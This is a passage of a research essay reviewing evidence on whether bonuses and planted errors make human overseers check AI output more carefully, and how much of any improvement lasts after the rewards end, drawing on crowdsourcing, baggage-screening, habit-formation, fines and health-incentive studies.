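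The scheme also fails if overseers can recognise planted errors without checking. Their effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. Yin and colleagues simulated workers who put this probability at 0.8ρ, which in the worked example would lower effort on ordinary outputs from 0.5 to 0.4. If overseers could spot every planted error at a glance, they would have no reason to check anything else, yet they would still get excellent test scores.

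The hardest planted errors to recognise are real mistakes that the AI made in the past and someone corrected. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that workers can spot test questions that come up repeatedly, so an employer needs a large supply of these mistakes. Altering correct outputs is easier in bulk, but the result may look artificial. If the output is a number, the change may be so small that it passes as acceptable or so large that it is obvious.

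### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Even if overseers can't tell which errors were planted, they may find those errors easier to catch than the AI's own mistakes. Lijo (2026) warns of this in *Counting the Bandages*, citing an experiment by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Five AI models reviewed 100 short code changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. Kumar and colleagues scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were correct. A perfect review scores 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

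This comparison almost certainly exaggerates the difference. The typical planted bug was in a five-line change, and none was in a change of more than 40 lines, while the typical real change was 117 lines long, so the effect of planting can't be separated from the effect of length. The researchers also identified the real bugs automatically, from the lines each fix altered, so some of the apparent misses may not have been misses. On a different set of 50 real changes, for which people had written the answers, the same model scored 0.364.

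All of these reviewers were AI models, so the results are weak evidence about human overseers. Lijo's own reviewer was also a model, which checked figures in financial briefs drafted by another model. He planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Employers may have the same problem, because an AI reliable enough to need planted errors makes few real ones to compare them with.

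The kind of planted error also matters. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company, but 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If an employer planted only swapped digits, which Beck and colleagues' workers found easy to spot, overseers could earn the full bonus without learning the reporting rules.

### People miss rare things even when they try

Overseers may also respond to the bonus less than the formula predicts. Yin and colleagues simulated workers whose effort was between a quarter and three quarters of the predicted level, or 0.125 to 0.375 in the worked example. Hettiachchi and colleagues studied real workers and found that bonuses paid after the task did not improve how accurately they drew boxes around faces in photographs. Regular test questions improved accuracy when workers saw afterwards how accurate they had been. The most effective version added warnings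 and bonuses based on the test results, and raised accuracy by 7.5% over work without tests. Planted items may therefore improve checking through feedback as well as pay.

Another obstacle for accuracy pay is the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets appear, not how long a person has been watching. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at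 fewer objects before giving up and become less willing to report a target. Money can partly offset the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

Planted targets can help even when people aren't paid to find them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The students did one block of 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra trials mixed in or grouped in the middle. They received feedback only on the extra trials. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the block included the extra trials, and they rarely reported a T that wasn't there.

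Where extra trials were mixed in, they all contained a T, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Few employers could realistically plant an error in one output out of six. Later experiments in the series suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and was mostly limited to targets resembling the planted ones. If the same holds for AI oversight, planting one kind of error would do little to help people find other kinds.

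This experiment comes close to testing what happens when extra targets are withdrawn. Becker and colleagues randomised the order of the blocks, so some students did the block with extra targets first and then continued without them. However, the analysis combines both orders, and students did 50 practice trials at the lower target rate before each block. Comparing the two orders could show whether any benefit carried over, but only within a short laboratory task.

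Planted targets do not always help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan. Two readers are a demanding comparison, so planted cases might still help someone who works alone.

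### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

Airports widely use planted targets. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's luggage. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was fictional. Many countries require the system, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes its use. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fictional weapons must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

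Screeners here have an incentive to avoid retraining rather than a bonus for each planted error they catch, so a screener safely above the minimum gains little from catching more. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the extra missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The screeners were looking for flaws, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. Still, a high hit rate on such images may overstate how well screeners would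 find a real weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, though differences between airports and tests could account for much of the gap.

None of the studies described here, including the one by Riz à Porta and colleagues, examined what happens when an airport reduces or stops projection. The outcome should depend on why projection works. If screeners search carefully to protect their test record, detection should fall as soon as they know that testing has ended. If projection works by making weapons seem common, detection should decline more gradually as screeners get used to seeing none. Some of the improvement could last if screeners have learned what an unfamiliar weapon looks like on an X-ray. Switching off projection also ends the regular test results it provides, so an airport would need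 another way to measure detection, such as sending testers through security with real prohibited items.

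## How an improvement could outlast the reward that caused it

In the pay models of Holstein and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues, checking falls back as soon as the reward stops, because nothing carries over from one day to the next. For an improvement to last, the reward has to change something that stays changed. In *Persistence* (2014), Frey and Rogers name four possibilities: a habit, a belief, a change that makes the behaviour easier to repeat, and reinforcement from outside the scheme. In a companion chapter, *Changing Behavior Beyond the Here and Now* (2014), Rogers and Frey point out that a behaviour often lasts for a different reason than the one that started it. A bonus may get a labeller to open the source table, but something else must explain why the labeller still opens it a year after the bonus ended.

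Lasting change seems to be the exception. In *What Happens When Payments End?*, Winkler-Schor and Brauer (2024) reviewed incentive programmes in health, education, sustainability and conservation. Most evaluations stopped measuring before the payments ended, and most of those that continued found that people went back to their old behaviour. They wanted studies that followed people for more than three months after payment and compared no incentive, an incentive alone, and an incentive plus something else. They found only a handful, and had to accept follow-ups as short as two weeks. The programmes that produced lasting change had all combined payment with something else.

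### Savings that stayed with the house

Frey and Rogers illustrate their four routes with the home energy report, a letter that compares a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Social Science Space's *How to Create Lasting Change* describes a study of more than 200,000 households in which the American company Opower sent these letters. Households that received them for two years kept using less energy than the control group for the next two years. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) estimate that the effect shrinks by 10–20% a year once the letters stop. At that rate, it would halve in three to seven years.

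These families might have got into the habit of turning off lights, come to think of themselves as economical, or bought a more efficient fridge. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of equipment from that of habits and beliefs by studying homes after the original residents moved out. When they move, the letters stop and the residents take their habits and beliefs with them, but much of the equipment stays. Across 38 field experiments, half of the energy saving remained in the home after such a move. Although the letters were meant to change how people behave, much of their lasting effect seems to have come from the efficient equipment people installed.

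Making future checking easier is probably the most promising way to make improvements last in AI oversight too. A developer working for a bonus might write automated tests that run on every change the coding agent makes, and a labeller might build a spreadsheet that flags totals that don't add up. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, such tools lower λ, the cost of effort. They keep working after the bonus ends, until the AI's output changes so much that they no longer catch its errors. But a week-long bonus gives people little reason to spend three days building a tool.

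Settings can last in the same way. Rogers and Frey cite a study in which automatic enrolment raised participation in an American workplace savings plan from 37% to 86%, and the saving continues until an employee stops it. A coding agent set to ask before deleting files will likewise keep asking. A developer tired of the prompts could also switch them off, and that change would last just as long. An employer could find out whether an improvement comes from the tools or the person by copying Brandon and colleagues' test and checking whether the improvement continues when a new overseer takes over the same tools.

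### What overseers learn while they are checking

A belief may need to change only once. Rogers and Frey describe an experiment by Gerber and colleagues on people who wrongly thought that their votes were public. Those who learned that the ballot was secret became more likely to vote, and telling them again would probably have added little. A belief like this lasts until experience contradicts it, rather than fading with time.

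An overseer's most important belief is about how often the AI is wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were sceptical about AI caught more errors. A bonus might make people more sceptical by getting them to find mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but only if there are enough mistakes to find. Suppose an overseer thinks the AI is wrong one time in 20, and a bonus gets them to check 500 outputs properly. If they find five errors, they learn that it is wrong about one time in 100, and they have less reason to check after the bonus than they had before it. Their checking would then rebound to below its original level, even though they are as conscientious as ever. Planting errors would delay this discovery only until overseers heard that the planting had stopped.

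Knowing where an AI fails is more useful to an overseer than knowing how often it fails. An overseer who has learned that the system confuses two columns in a certain kind of table can check for that mistake quickly, and the knowledge stays useful until the system stops making it. That may happen soon, since AI companies often replace their models within months.

### Colleagues who can't see the checking

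Other people can help sustain someone's changed behaviour after a scheme ends. Prompting someone to vote in one election often raises turnout in later ones. Rogers and Frey suggest that this may be partly because campaigns use public records to see who voted and target those people more heavily. Something similar could happen to an overseer. In the video-captioning operation described in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, annotators who did well became reviewers, so a bonus could move a careful annotator into a job that consists of checking.

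Social norms could also help. Winkler-Schor and Brauer argue that when an incentive gets most of a group to do something, members may come to see it as normal and even right, because they underestimate how much money motivates the others. But colleagues rarely see how carefully someone has checked an output. They do see how long it took, and a team with a deadline is more likely to complain about a ten-minute approval than to praise it. A norm of careful checking would therefore need some visible sign, such as written comments on each piece of code. The norm would also be fragile if the whole team lost its bonus at once, because everyone would see everyone else slacken.

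### A stable cue but a varying task

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an act, so the situation brings the act to mind without a decision. Carden and Wood (2018) describe experiments where people practised making sushi in a computer game. After long practice, people who saw one step could quickly report the next, and the strength of these links determined how well the habit persisted. To build such a link, a reward has to get people to repeat the same act in the same setting. Winkler-Schor and Brauer add that rewards are especially likely to do this when people receive them close to the act in time and place.

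AI oversight offers a stable cue for a habit, since a developer may see the same approval box dozens of times a day. But the right response varies, so good checking requires a fresh judgement of each case. Only the steps before the judgement can become automatic, such as opening the source document or scrolling down to the rules. Someone can do both out of habit without thinking about what they are reading.

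Approving is much more likely to become a habit than careful checking, because it takes the same click every time and work resumes at once. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its prompts, so a bonus for careful checking would often have to break the habit of approving as well as build a new one. The new habit would also depend on its cue, so a redesigned screen could end it suddenly.

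A small model shows how quickly a habit might fade. Let *a* be the amount of checking above or below its level before the scheme, so that *a* = 0 is the baseline. It depends on any change in the overseer's own motivation (*m*), on the reward (*r*) and on a stock of habit (*S*):

a = m + r + 0.5S

After each period, the stock moves a fifth of the way towards what the overseer actually did:

S′ = 0.8S + 0.2a

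Suppose an employer introduces a reward of *r* = 1 and *m* stays at zero. Checking rises to 1, then keeps rising as the habit builds, until *a* and *S* both settle at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. When the reward stops, *a* drops at once to 0.5 × 2 = 1, a retained share of 50%. Because *a* is now lower than *S*, the stock of habit shrinks to 0.8*S* + 0.2 × 0.5*S* = 0.9*S*, and checking falls by 10% each period. After ten periods, checking is 0.35 above baseline, and the retained share is about 17%.

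The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that persistence by habit depends on how long the reward lasts and, even more, on the weight on habit. If the reward lasts five periods instead of a long time, *a* is 0.41 just after withdrawal, or 30% of its last rewarded level. If the weight on habit is 0.1 instead of 0.5, which seems more realistic for work that depends on judgement, only 10% of the improvement survives the first period without a reward, and the remainder shrinks by 18% a period.

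### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, studied habit formation in a much simpler act, washing hands with soap before dinner, among 2,943 households in 105 Indian villages. Almost every household had soap, but only 14% said they used it before eating. The researchers gave some households a wall-mounted soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press, so nobody had to watch.

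Some households received only the dispenser. Others were also monitored and got a report every two weeks on how regularly they had washed. A third group got the reports plus a ticket, exchangeable for household goods, for each day they used the dispenser before dinner. Monitoring raised washing by 23% compared with the dispenser alone, and monitoring with tickets raised it by more than 70%. After four months, the researchers stopped the reports and tickets but kept recording how regularly the households washed.

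Washing stayed higher for several months. The published version of the study, *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), reports that the effects of both monitoring and incentives persisted well after they ended. The American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022) follows the ticket group for longer. Households with tickets washed 62% of the time, compared with 36% for those with only the dispenser. After the tickets stopped, the ticket households eventually fell back to the dispenser-only level, but the next winter they washed nearly twice as often as the dispenser-only households.

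The slow decline fits the habit model, but the return of washing in winter doesn't, because in the model a faded habit doesn't come back. Winter is the peak season for respiratory infections, so it may have worked as a cue. Families may also have learned that washing matters most then, which would be a changed belief. Either way, researchers who stopped measuring before the second winter would have put the retained share at zero.

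Hussam and colleagues use a different model, in which a habit can sustain itself. Each day a person either washes (*w* = 1) or doesn't (*w* = 0), and the habit stock *k* follows the rule k′ = γk + w. Someone who thinks only about today washes if σk is greater than *x*, where σ is the strength of the habit and *x* is the effort of washing. With γ = 0.8, σ = 0.3 and x = 1, a person with no habit never starts. If a reward gets them to wash for five days running, *k* reaches 3.36, σk is just over 1, and they carry on without the reward. In time *k* approaches 5, but if they then run out of soap for two days, it falls to 3.2 and they stop for good. If interruptions like this hit households at different times, average washing would decline gradually even though each household stopped abruptly. For an overseer, the interruption might be a holiday or a week on another project.

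The researchers also tested whether people know that they are forming a habit. If washing today makes it easier to wash next month, someone who knows this and expects a reason to wash next month should start now. The researchers told some households weeks in advance that monitoring would begin on a certain date. Before that date, these households washed 39% more than households that were not expecting monitoring, and the difference grew as the date approached.

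Reminders could explain part of this result, because the surveyors put a sticker with the date on the dispenser and mentioned it at every visit. Other households got the same sticker and reminders about a future tripling of their tickets, and they did not wash more than usual. But they had little to prepare for, because they already washed often and the tripling raised washing by only 8% when it came. The evidence therefore favours habit but does not rule out reminders.

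The most lasting change may have come from the dispensers. Eight months after receiving one, households reported that their children had 39.5% fewer days of loose stools and 23% fewer days of acute respiratory infection than children in households without one. Hussam and colleagues could not detect a difference in health between families who got only the dispenser and those who also got monitoring or tickets. This resembles Brandon and colleagues' result with energy, in that equipment that makes the act easier keeps working when the payments stop.

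Handwashing is almost ideally suited to habit because it is one simple act with one cue, and the dispenser hung where the family ate or kept its water. Even so, the lead in handwashing that the tickets had created disappeared for part of the year. Checking AI output is much less suited to habit, so employers should expect less of any improvement to last.

### When a reward weakens a person's own motivation

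A reward could also leave people less willing to check than before. Overseers who checked because they cared about the patient or took pride in the work may come to see checking as something they do for money, and stop when the payments end. Winkler-Schor and Brauer give an example of such crowding-out from Cambodia, where landholders had valued their forests for food, fuelwood and medicine but focused more on the financial benefits after a conservation programme began to pay them.

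In the habit model, crowding-out means that *m* is below zero when the reward ends. The table compares *m* = 0 with *m* = −0.2, a loss of motivation one fifth the size of the reward.

| | Checking if m = 0 | Checking if m = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in force | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Just after withdrawal | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 periods later | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10 periods later | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 20 periods later | 0.12 | −0.25 |
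| Eventually | 0 | −0.40 |

For ten periods, the overseer with less motivation still checks more than before the scheme, because the habit has not yet worn off. A study that ended after five periods would measure a retained share of 15% and miss the rebound. The eventual fall is twice the loss of motivation, because checking less also weakens any checking habit the overseer had before the scheme.

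Psychologists have argued for decades about whether *m* falls. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting task with or without a reward, and researchers then leave them free to continue or do something else. In 1971, Edward Deci published the first finding that rewards could undermine motivation. Cameron and Pierce combined the available experiments in 1994 and judged the effect minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) call that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, which gives their side of the dispute.

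Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) covers 128 studies. Rewards reduced how much people worked on a task when they were free to choose, by 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for doing the task, 0.36 for completing it, and 0.28 for doing it well. The smallest drop would put the average rewarded person at about the 39th percentile of people without a reward. Self-reported interest in the task fell by less than half as much. Praise and other positive feedback increased free-choice work. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

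It is unclear how much of this applies to AI overseers. Their employer expects them to check, but an overseer whose effort nobody can see is nearly as free to do something else as a participant in one of these experiments. However, the theory is about activities that people enjoy, and few people enjoy reading permission prompts. Overseers who find the job dull have little enjoyment to lose, though they may still have a sense of duty. The result for positive feedback suggests that telling overseers what they caught might do less harm than paying them for it.

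### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran the best-known field test of crowding-out, and theirs includes a withdrawal. They recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) for arriving ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, with a notice on the board. Averages from the published weekly counts show what happened:

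| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | Last four weeks of the fine | Four weeks after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine | 8.0 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Control centres | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

The fine was meant to reduce lateness, but lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The gap between the groups was about ten late arrivals a week both during the fine and after it, so nearly all of the effect lasted.

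Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that the harm lasted because the fine changed what parents believed, which requires no change in their motivation. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious. From the fine, they learned that the worst consequence was ten shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. Many readers instead conclude that the fine turned a moral duty into a service that parents could buy.

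An employer could make the same mistake with AI overseers. At first, the overseers might worry that they could lose their job for missing errors. A small deduction for each missed error would teach them how little a miss costs, and they would remember this after the deductions ended.

The study covers only ten centres in one part of one city, and four weeks may be too short for a norm to recover. The result also depends on the design of the fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine for late parents at 32 municipal centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began. The city had designed the fine with a group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city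 could exclude the children of persistent offenders, so parents had little reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen.

Deschamps and Pénin compare one year with the next, so other changes could account for some of the fall. Lateness was also much rarer in their study than in Haifa, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. The fine was still in force, so the study cannot show what happens after a fine ends.

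In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to online survey participants and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, a fine reduced participants' expected lateness but did not change their moral judgment of lateness. People's predictions about themselves in a survey are weak evidence against what parents did in Haifa, but the result suggests that the reversal does not always happen.

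The size of a reward matters too. Deschamps and Pénin cite another of Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments, "Pay enough or don't pay at all", in which children collected donations for charity. A small payment can displace a person's own motivation without being enough to replace it, while a large one can more than make up for the loss, but only while it continues. If a large bonus displaces as much motivation as a small one, the overseer will be no more motivated after it ends than after a small one ends.

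People also see rewards and fines as signs of what their employer thinks of them. Deschamps and Pénin note that people may take a bonus as recognition of their work ethic, which can strengthen their motivation, whereas a sanction is more likely to weaken it. Constant surveillance could likewise weaken the motivation of a team that had been checking conscientiously.

The handwashing experiment is some evidence that rewards do not always crowd out motivation. Households that had received tickets fell back to the level of those with only a dispenser, not below it, and later washed more. But few of these families had washed with soap before, so there was little motivation for the tickets to displace. By the same reasoning, a bonus is riskier for radiologists who already read every scan carefully than for online workers who approve whatever the AI suggests.

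## What happens to health habits and treatment adherence after payments end

Researchers in the West Bengal hand-washing study could follow families after their tickets stopped because a sensor kept recording their hand-washing. Gyms also record visits, since members swipe a card or log in at the door. Researchers can use these records to track attendance for months before and after a payment scheme without watching members.

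### Eight visits for $100

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid 80 students at the University of Chicago $25 to visit the gym once within a week. They then offered half of these students another $100 for eight more visits over the next four weeks. A control group of 40 students got nothing for exercising.

Students who had been offered $100 went to the gym 1.24 times a week in the seven weeks after the payments ended, up from 0.60 before the study. Attendance hardly changed in the control group (0.59 before and 0.56 after) or among students paid for a single visit (0.70 and 0.76). A second study, at the University of California, San Diego, gave all 156 participants $175, so the groups differed only in how often they had to exercise. Those required to make eight visits in a month went from 0.52 visits a week beforehand to 1.46 in the 13 weeks afterwards, while the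 control group went from 0.81 to 1.10. Attendance didn't decline noticeably during either follow-up, but both follow-ups ended with the academic year.

All of the gain came from people who had previously gone less than once a week. In Chicago, 12 of the 27 such students offered $100 became regular visitors. The 13 who were already regulars did not change how often they went. In San Diego, regulars who had to make eight visits went slightly less often afterwards, while regulars in the control group went slightly more. This could be crowding-out, but the eight-visit group included only 11 regulars, and the difference could easily be chance.

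Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, reanalysed the Chicago data, including attendance during the paid month. Students offered $100 made 1.50 more visits a week during that month than students paid for one visit, and 0.64 more afterwards, so 43% of the increase lasted. That figure is an average, and few students kept 43% of their own improvement. Thirteen of the 40 went at least one extra time a week afterwards, and many of the others returned to their old routine.

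### The same offer at Berkeley

Acland and Levy made nearly the same offer to students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who had said they did not regularly go to a gym. Their analysis covers 111 people. Everyone could earn $25 for a first visit, and about half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. The $100 offer raised attendance by 1.45 visits a week, almost exactly as much as in Chicago. In the eight weeks after it ended, the gain was only 0.19 visits a week, or 13% of the original increase. Hardly anyone used the gym during the winter break that followed. In the next semester, the difference was 0.10 visits a week, too small to tell apart from zero.

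Even the 13% figure is disputed. März (2019) argues in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that Acland and Levy reported some of their estimates incorrectly and that the correct ones do not confirm any lasting effect. The original result was barely statistically significant, so a small correction would be enough to make it non-significant, though that would not prove the effect was zero. Based on Acland and Levy's figures, the retained share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 26%.

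The researchers also asked participants to predict their own attendance, both before and after the paid month. They showed each participant vouchers that would pay $1 to $7 per gym visit in a particular week, and asked how much cash the participant would take instead. Someone who values a $2-per-visit voucher at $6 presumably expects to go about three times. Participants also forecast their visits directly. Before the paid month, they predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make. Afterwards, they still predicted two to four times as many.

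Over the month, people who could earn the $100 lowered their forecasts by less than the control group did. Acland and Levy conclude that these people had not foreseen the habit they would form. If März is right that no habit formed, they may instead have been overconfident after the paid month. Either way, employers should not rely much on overseers' own predictions of whether they will keep checking after a bonus ends.

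### Putting one's own money at stake

Larger trials have found less persistence than the Chicago study. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* describes an experiment with 836 people who had just joined a private gym. Some could earn $30, $60 or an item worth $30 by going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards had only a moderate effect during those weeks and none on later attendance. This is a fairly weak test of persistence, because the members had little new behavior to keep up. But they had chosen to join a gym, so a lack of interest in exercise is unlikely to explain the result.

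In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. Some could earn $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three times a week for four weeks, and their attendance doubled. A quarter of the increase remained in the month after the payments stopped, and most of that had gone by the second month.

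At the end of the four weeks, the researchers offered a commitment contract to a randomly chosen half of the paid group. Employees could put up some of their own money and pledge to keep using the gym for two months. If they went more than two weeks without a visit, the money went to charity. Otherwise, they got it back with nothing added. Only about 12% accepted, yet the group offered the contract, including those who declined, kept half of its increase in gym use over the two months.

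The effect during the contracts doesn't count as persistence, because people with a contract still had money at stake. The results after the contracts ended are more impressive. Royer and colleagues could still detect an effect a year after the original payments, and in the published version they detected it several years later.

It is unclear how so few contracts could have had this effect. The comparison is between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, so the difference can't be explained by keen employees being more likely to accept. During the two months of the contracts, the difference was roughly a third of the control group's average attendance. If it came entirely from the 12% who signed, each of them must have added about three times that average. This is possible, since the average includes people who never went. However, the American Economic Association's *When do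 financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016) notes that gym members who already went often were more likely to sign than those who rarely went, and they could keep a promise to go once a fortnight without going more than before. The offer may also have led some people to resolve to go more often without signing.

A 2006 study of a similar contract for smokers, described by the American Economic Association, provides some support. In a surprise test six months after the incentive ended, people with contracts had less nicotine in their urine.

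| | Effect while payment lasted | Effect afterwards | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, Chicago | +1.50 visits a week | +0.64 over seven weeks | 43% |
| Acland and Levy, before winter break | +1.45 visits a week | +0.19 over eight weeks | 13% (disputed) |
| Acland and Levy, after winter break | +1.45 visits a week | +0.10 | 7% (could be zero) |
| Royer and colleagues, payment only | Attendance doubled | First month | 25% |
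| Royer and colleagues, payment and contract offer | Attendance doubled | First two months | 50% (contracts in force) |

The Chicago study had 40 students in each group, so its retained share could be anywhere from about 18% to 68%. That range overlaps with Berkeley's and includes the 25% that Royer and colleagues found, which makes the Chicago result less of an outlier than it looks. For payment alone, 25% after a month or two is probably a better estimate than 43%, and there is little evidence that even this much lasts through a long interruption.

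How an employer describes the payment may also matter. *Does Loss Aversion Beat Procrastination?* (März, 2017) compared gym incentives that let people earn money by exercising with ones that made them lose the same amount by not exercising. Attendance stayed higher after the incentive ended only in the group that stood to lose money. März therefore thinks a gym incentive can create a habit, despite disputing that one formed at Berkeley.

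### Why smoking reviews and exercise reviews disagree

*Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* (Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) combined 34 randomised trials involving 10,585 adults. The trials paid people to stop smoking, exercise more, or reach targets such as a lower weight. In some trials, the last payment coincided with the last measurement, so participants still had a reason to do well that day. Unlike earlier reviews, this one separated those results from results measured after the payments ended.

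Two to three months after payments ended, people who had been eligible for them had 2.11 times the control groups' odds of meeting the target, with a wide range of uncertainty (1.21 to 3.67). If 10% of a control group met the target, about 19% of the group eligible for payments would. Beyond three months, the review found no significant effect.

Most of the lasting effect was on smoking. Payments helped people reach targets for weight and similar measures early in the schemes, but the improvement did not last after payments ended. The review found no effect on physical activity at any point.

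By contrast, Giles, Robalino and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Financial Incentives for Health Behaviour Change*, found that at follow-ups of more than six months, people offered an incentive were 1.5 times as likely to have quit smoking as those who weren't. At follow-ups of up to six months, they were about 2.5 times as likely.

The two reviews agree more than this suggests, since both find that the effect weakens with time. The long-term result in Giles and colleagues is only just significant, and the trials behind it vary widely. Mantzari and colleagues split the time after payment into shorter intervals, which leaves fewer trials in each, and acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect a later effect. The reviews also included different trials. Giles and colleagues excluded trials of patients in treatment and trials whose rewards depended entirely on a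 lottery. Some of the effect on smoking may well last beyond six months, but neither review can establish how much.

*The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity* (2020) reviews 51 exercise trials with 17,773 participants. At the end of the incentive period, payments had raised attendance at gyms or classes by 0.46 standard deviations, and after they stopped, the difference was 0.10. For step counts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.11. The later effect was therefore 22% of the earlier one for attendance and 44% for steps. These percentages don't measure exactly how much of the effect lasted, because fewer trials measured what happened after payments stopped, and those trials may not have been typical.

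Mantzari and colleagues could easily have missed effects this small. Their search ended in 2012, when there were few exercise trials to include, and their outcome was whether people had reached a set target. Someone who walks an extra 500 steps a day may still fall short of the target. By the standard conversion, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 1.2, which a handful of trials would be unlikely to detect. A follow-up of AI overseers would have the same problem if it recorded only whether each person passed an audit. Recording the share of errors each person catches would reveal smaller changes.

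It is unclear whether larger payments have longer-lasting effects. Mantzari and colleagues found no evidence that the effects of incentives worth $400 or more lasted longer than those of smaller ones. In the long-term smoking trials that Giles and colleagues analysed, each additional $100 was associated with a relative increase of about 10% in the effect, but that estimate rests on eight comparisons between trials that differed in many other ways. An employer who doubles a bonus therefore can't count on a more lasting improvement.

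### Ten dollars a month for HIV care

HIV patients have to take medicine for life, but payment schemes usually last a few months. Winters, Katabaro and colleagues (2026), in *How do repeated financial incentives affect HIV care-seeking behaviours over time?*, studied what happens after payments end. They randomly assigned 32 clinics in Tanzania to offer either ordinary care or ordinary care plus cash. The 1,990 patients had started antiretroviral therapy, which suppresses HIV, within the previous 30 days. Patients at the clinics offering cash could receive about $10 a month for keeping their appointments, up to six times.

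During those six months, patients eligible for the cash missed appointments by more than four days at about half the rate of the control group. Their adherence to the medicine fell below 90% at 0.58 times the control group's rate, and they went more than 28 days without medicine at 0.54 times the rate. After the payments ended, there was no effect on any of these outcomes. The monthly figures show a large benefit from the second month to the sixth and none in the seventh, so the benefit disappeared almost entirely within weeks.

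Most patients stayed on treatment with or without the cash. According to the trial's main report, *Impact of financial incentives on viral suppression among adults initiating HIV treatment*, 83% of participants across both groups were still on treatment with the virus suppressed after 12 months. After six months, those who had received the cash no longer did better than the rest.

The method of analysis may also hide some lasting benefit from the payments. Winters and colleagues measured how long patients went before lapsing. If they counted only each patient's first lapse, many of the control patients most likely to miss appointments would have left the comparison before the seventh month, while more of the similar patients in the paid group would have remained. The control group would then look better after six months than it was. A study of how long overseers go before missing their first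 planted error would have the same flaw. Researchers can avoid it by continuing to record every overseer's misses after the first.

*Experiences and perceptions of conditional cash incentive provision and cessation* (Giordano, Lewis-Kulzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies of HIV care, including the group's own work in Kenya, also suggest that improvements disappear after cash incentives end.

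It's unlikely that patients stopped because the money had weakened their intrinsic motivation. *Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Czaicki, Dow and colleagues, 2018) studied 469 people with HIV in another Tanzanian trial of food and cash incentives and found that intrinsic motivation increased.

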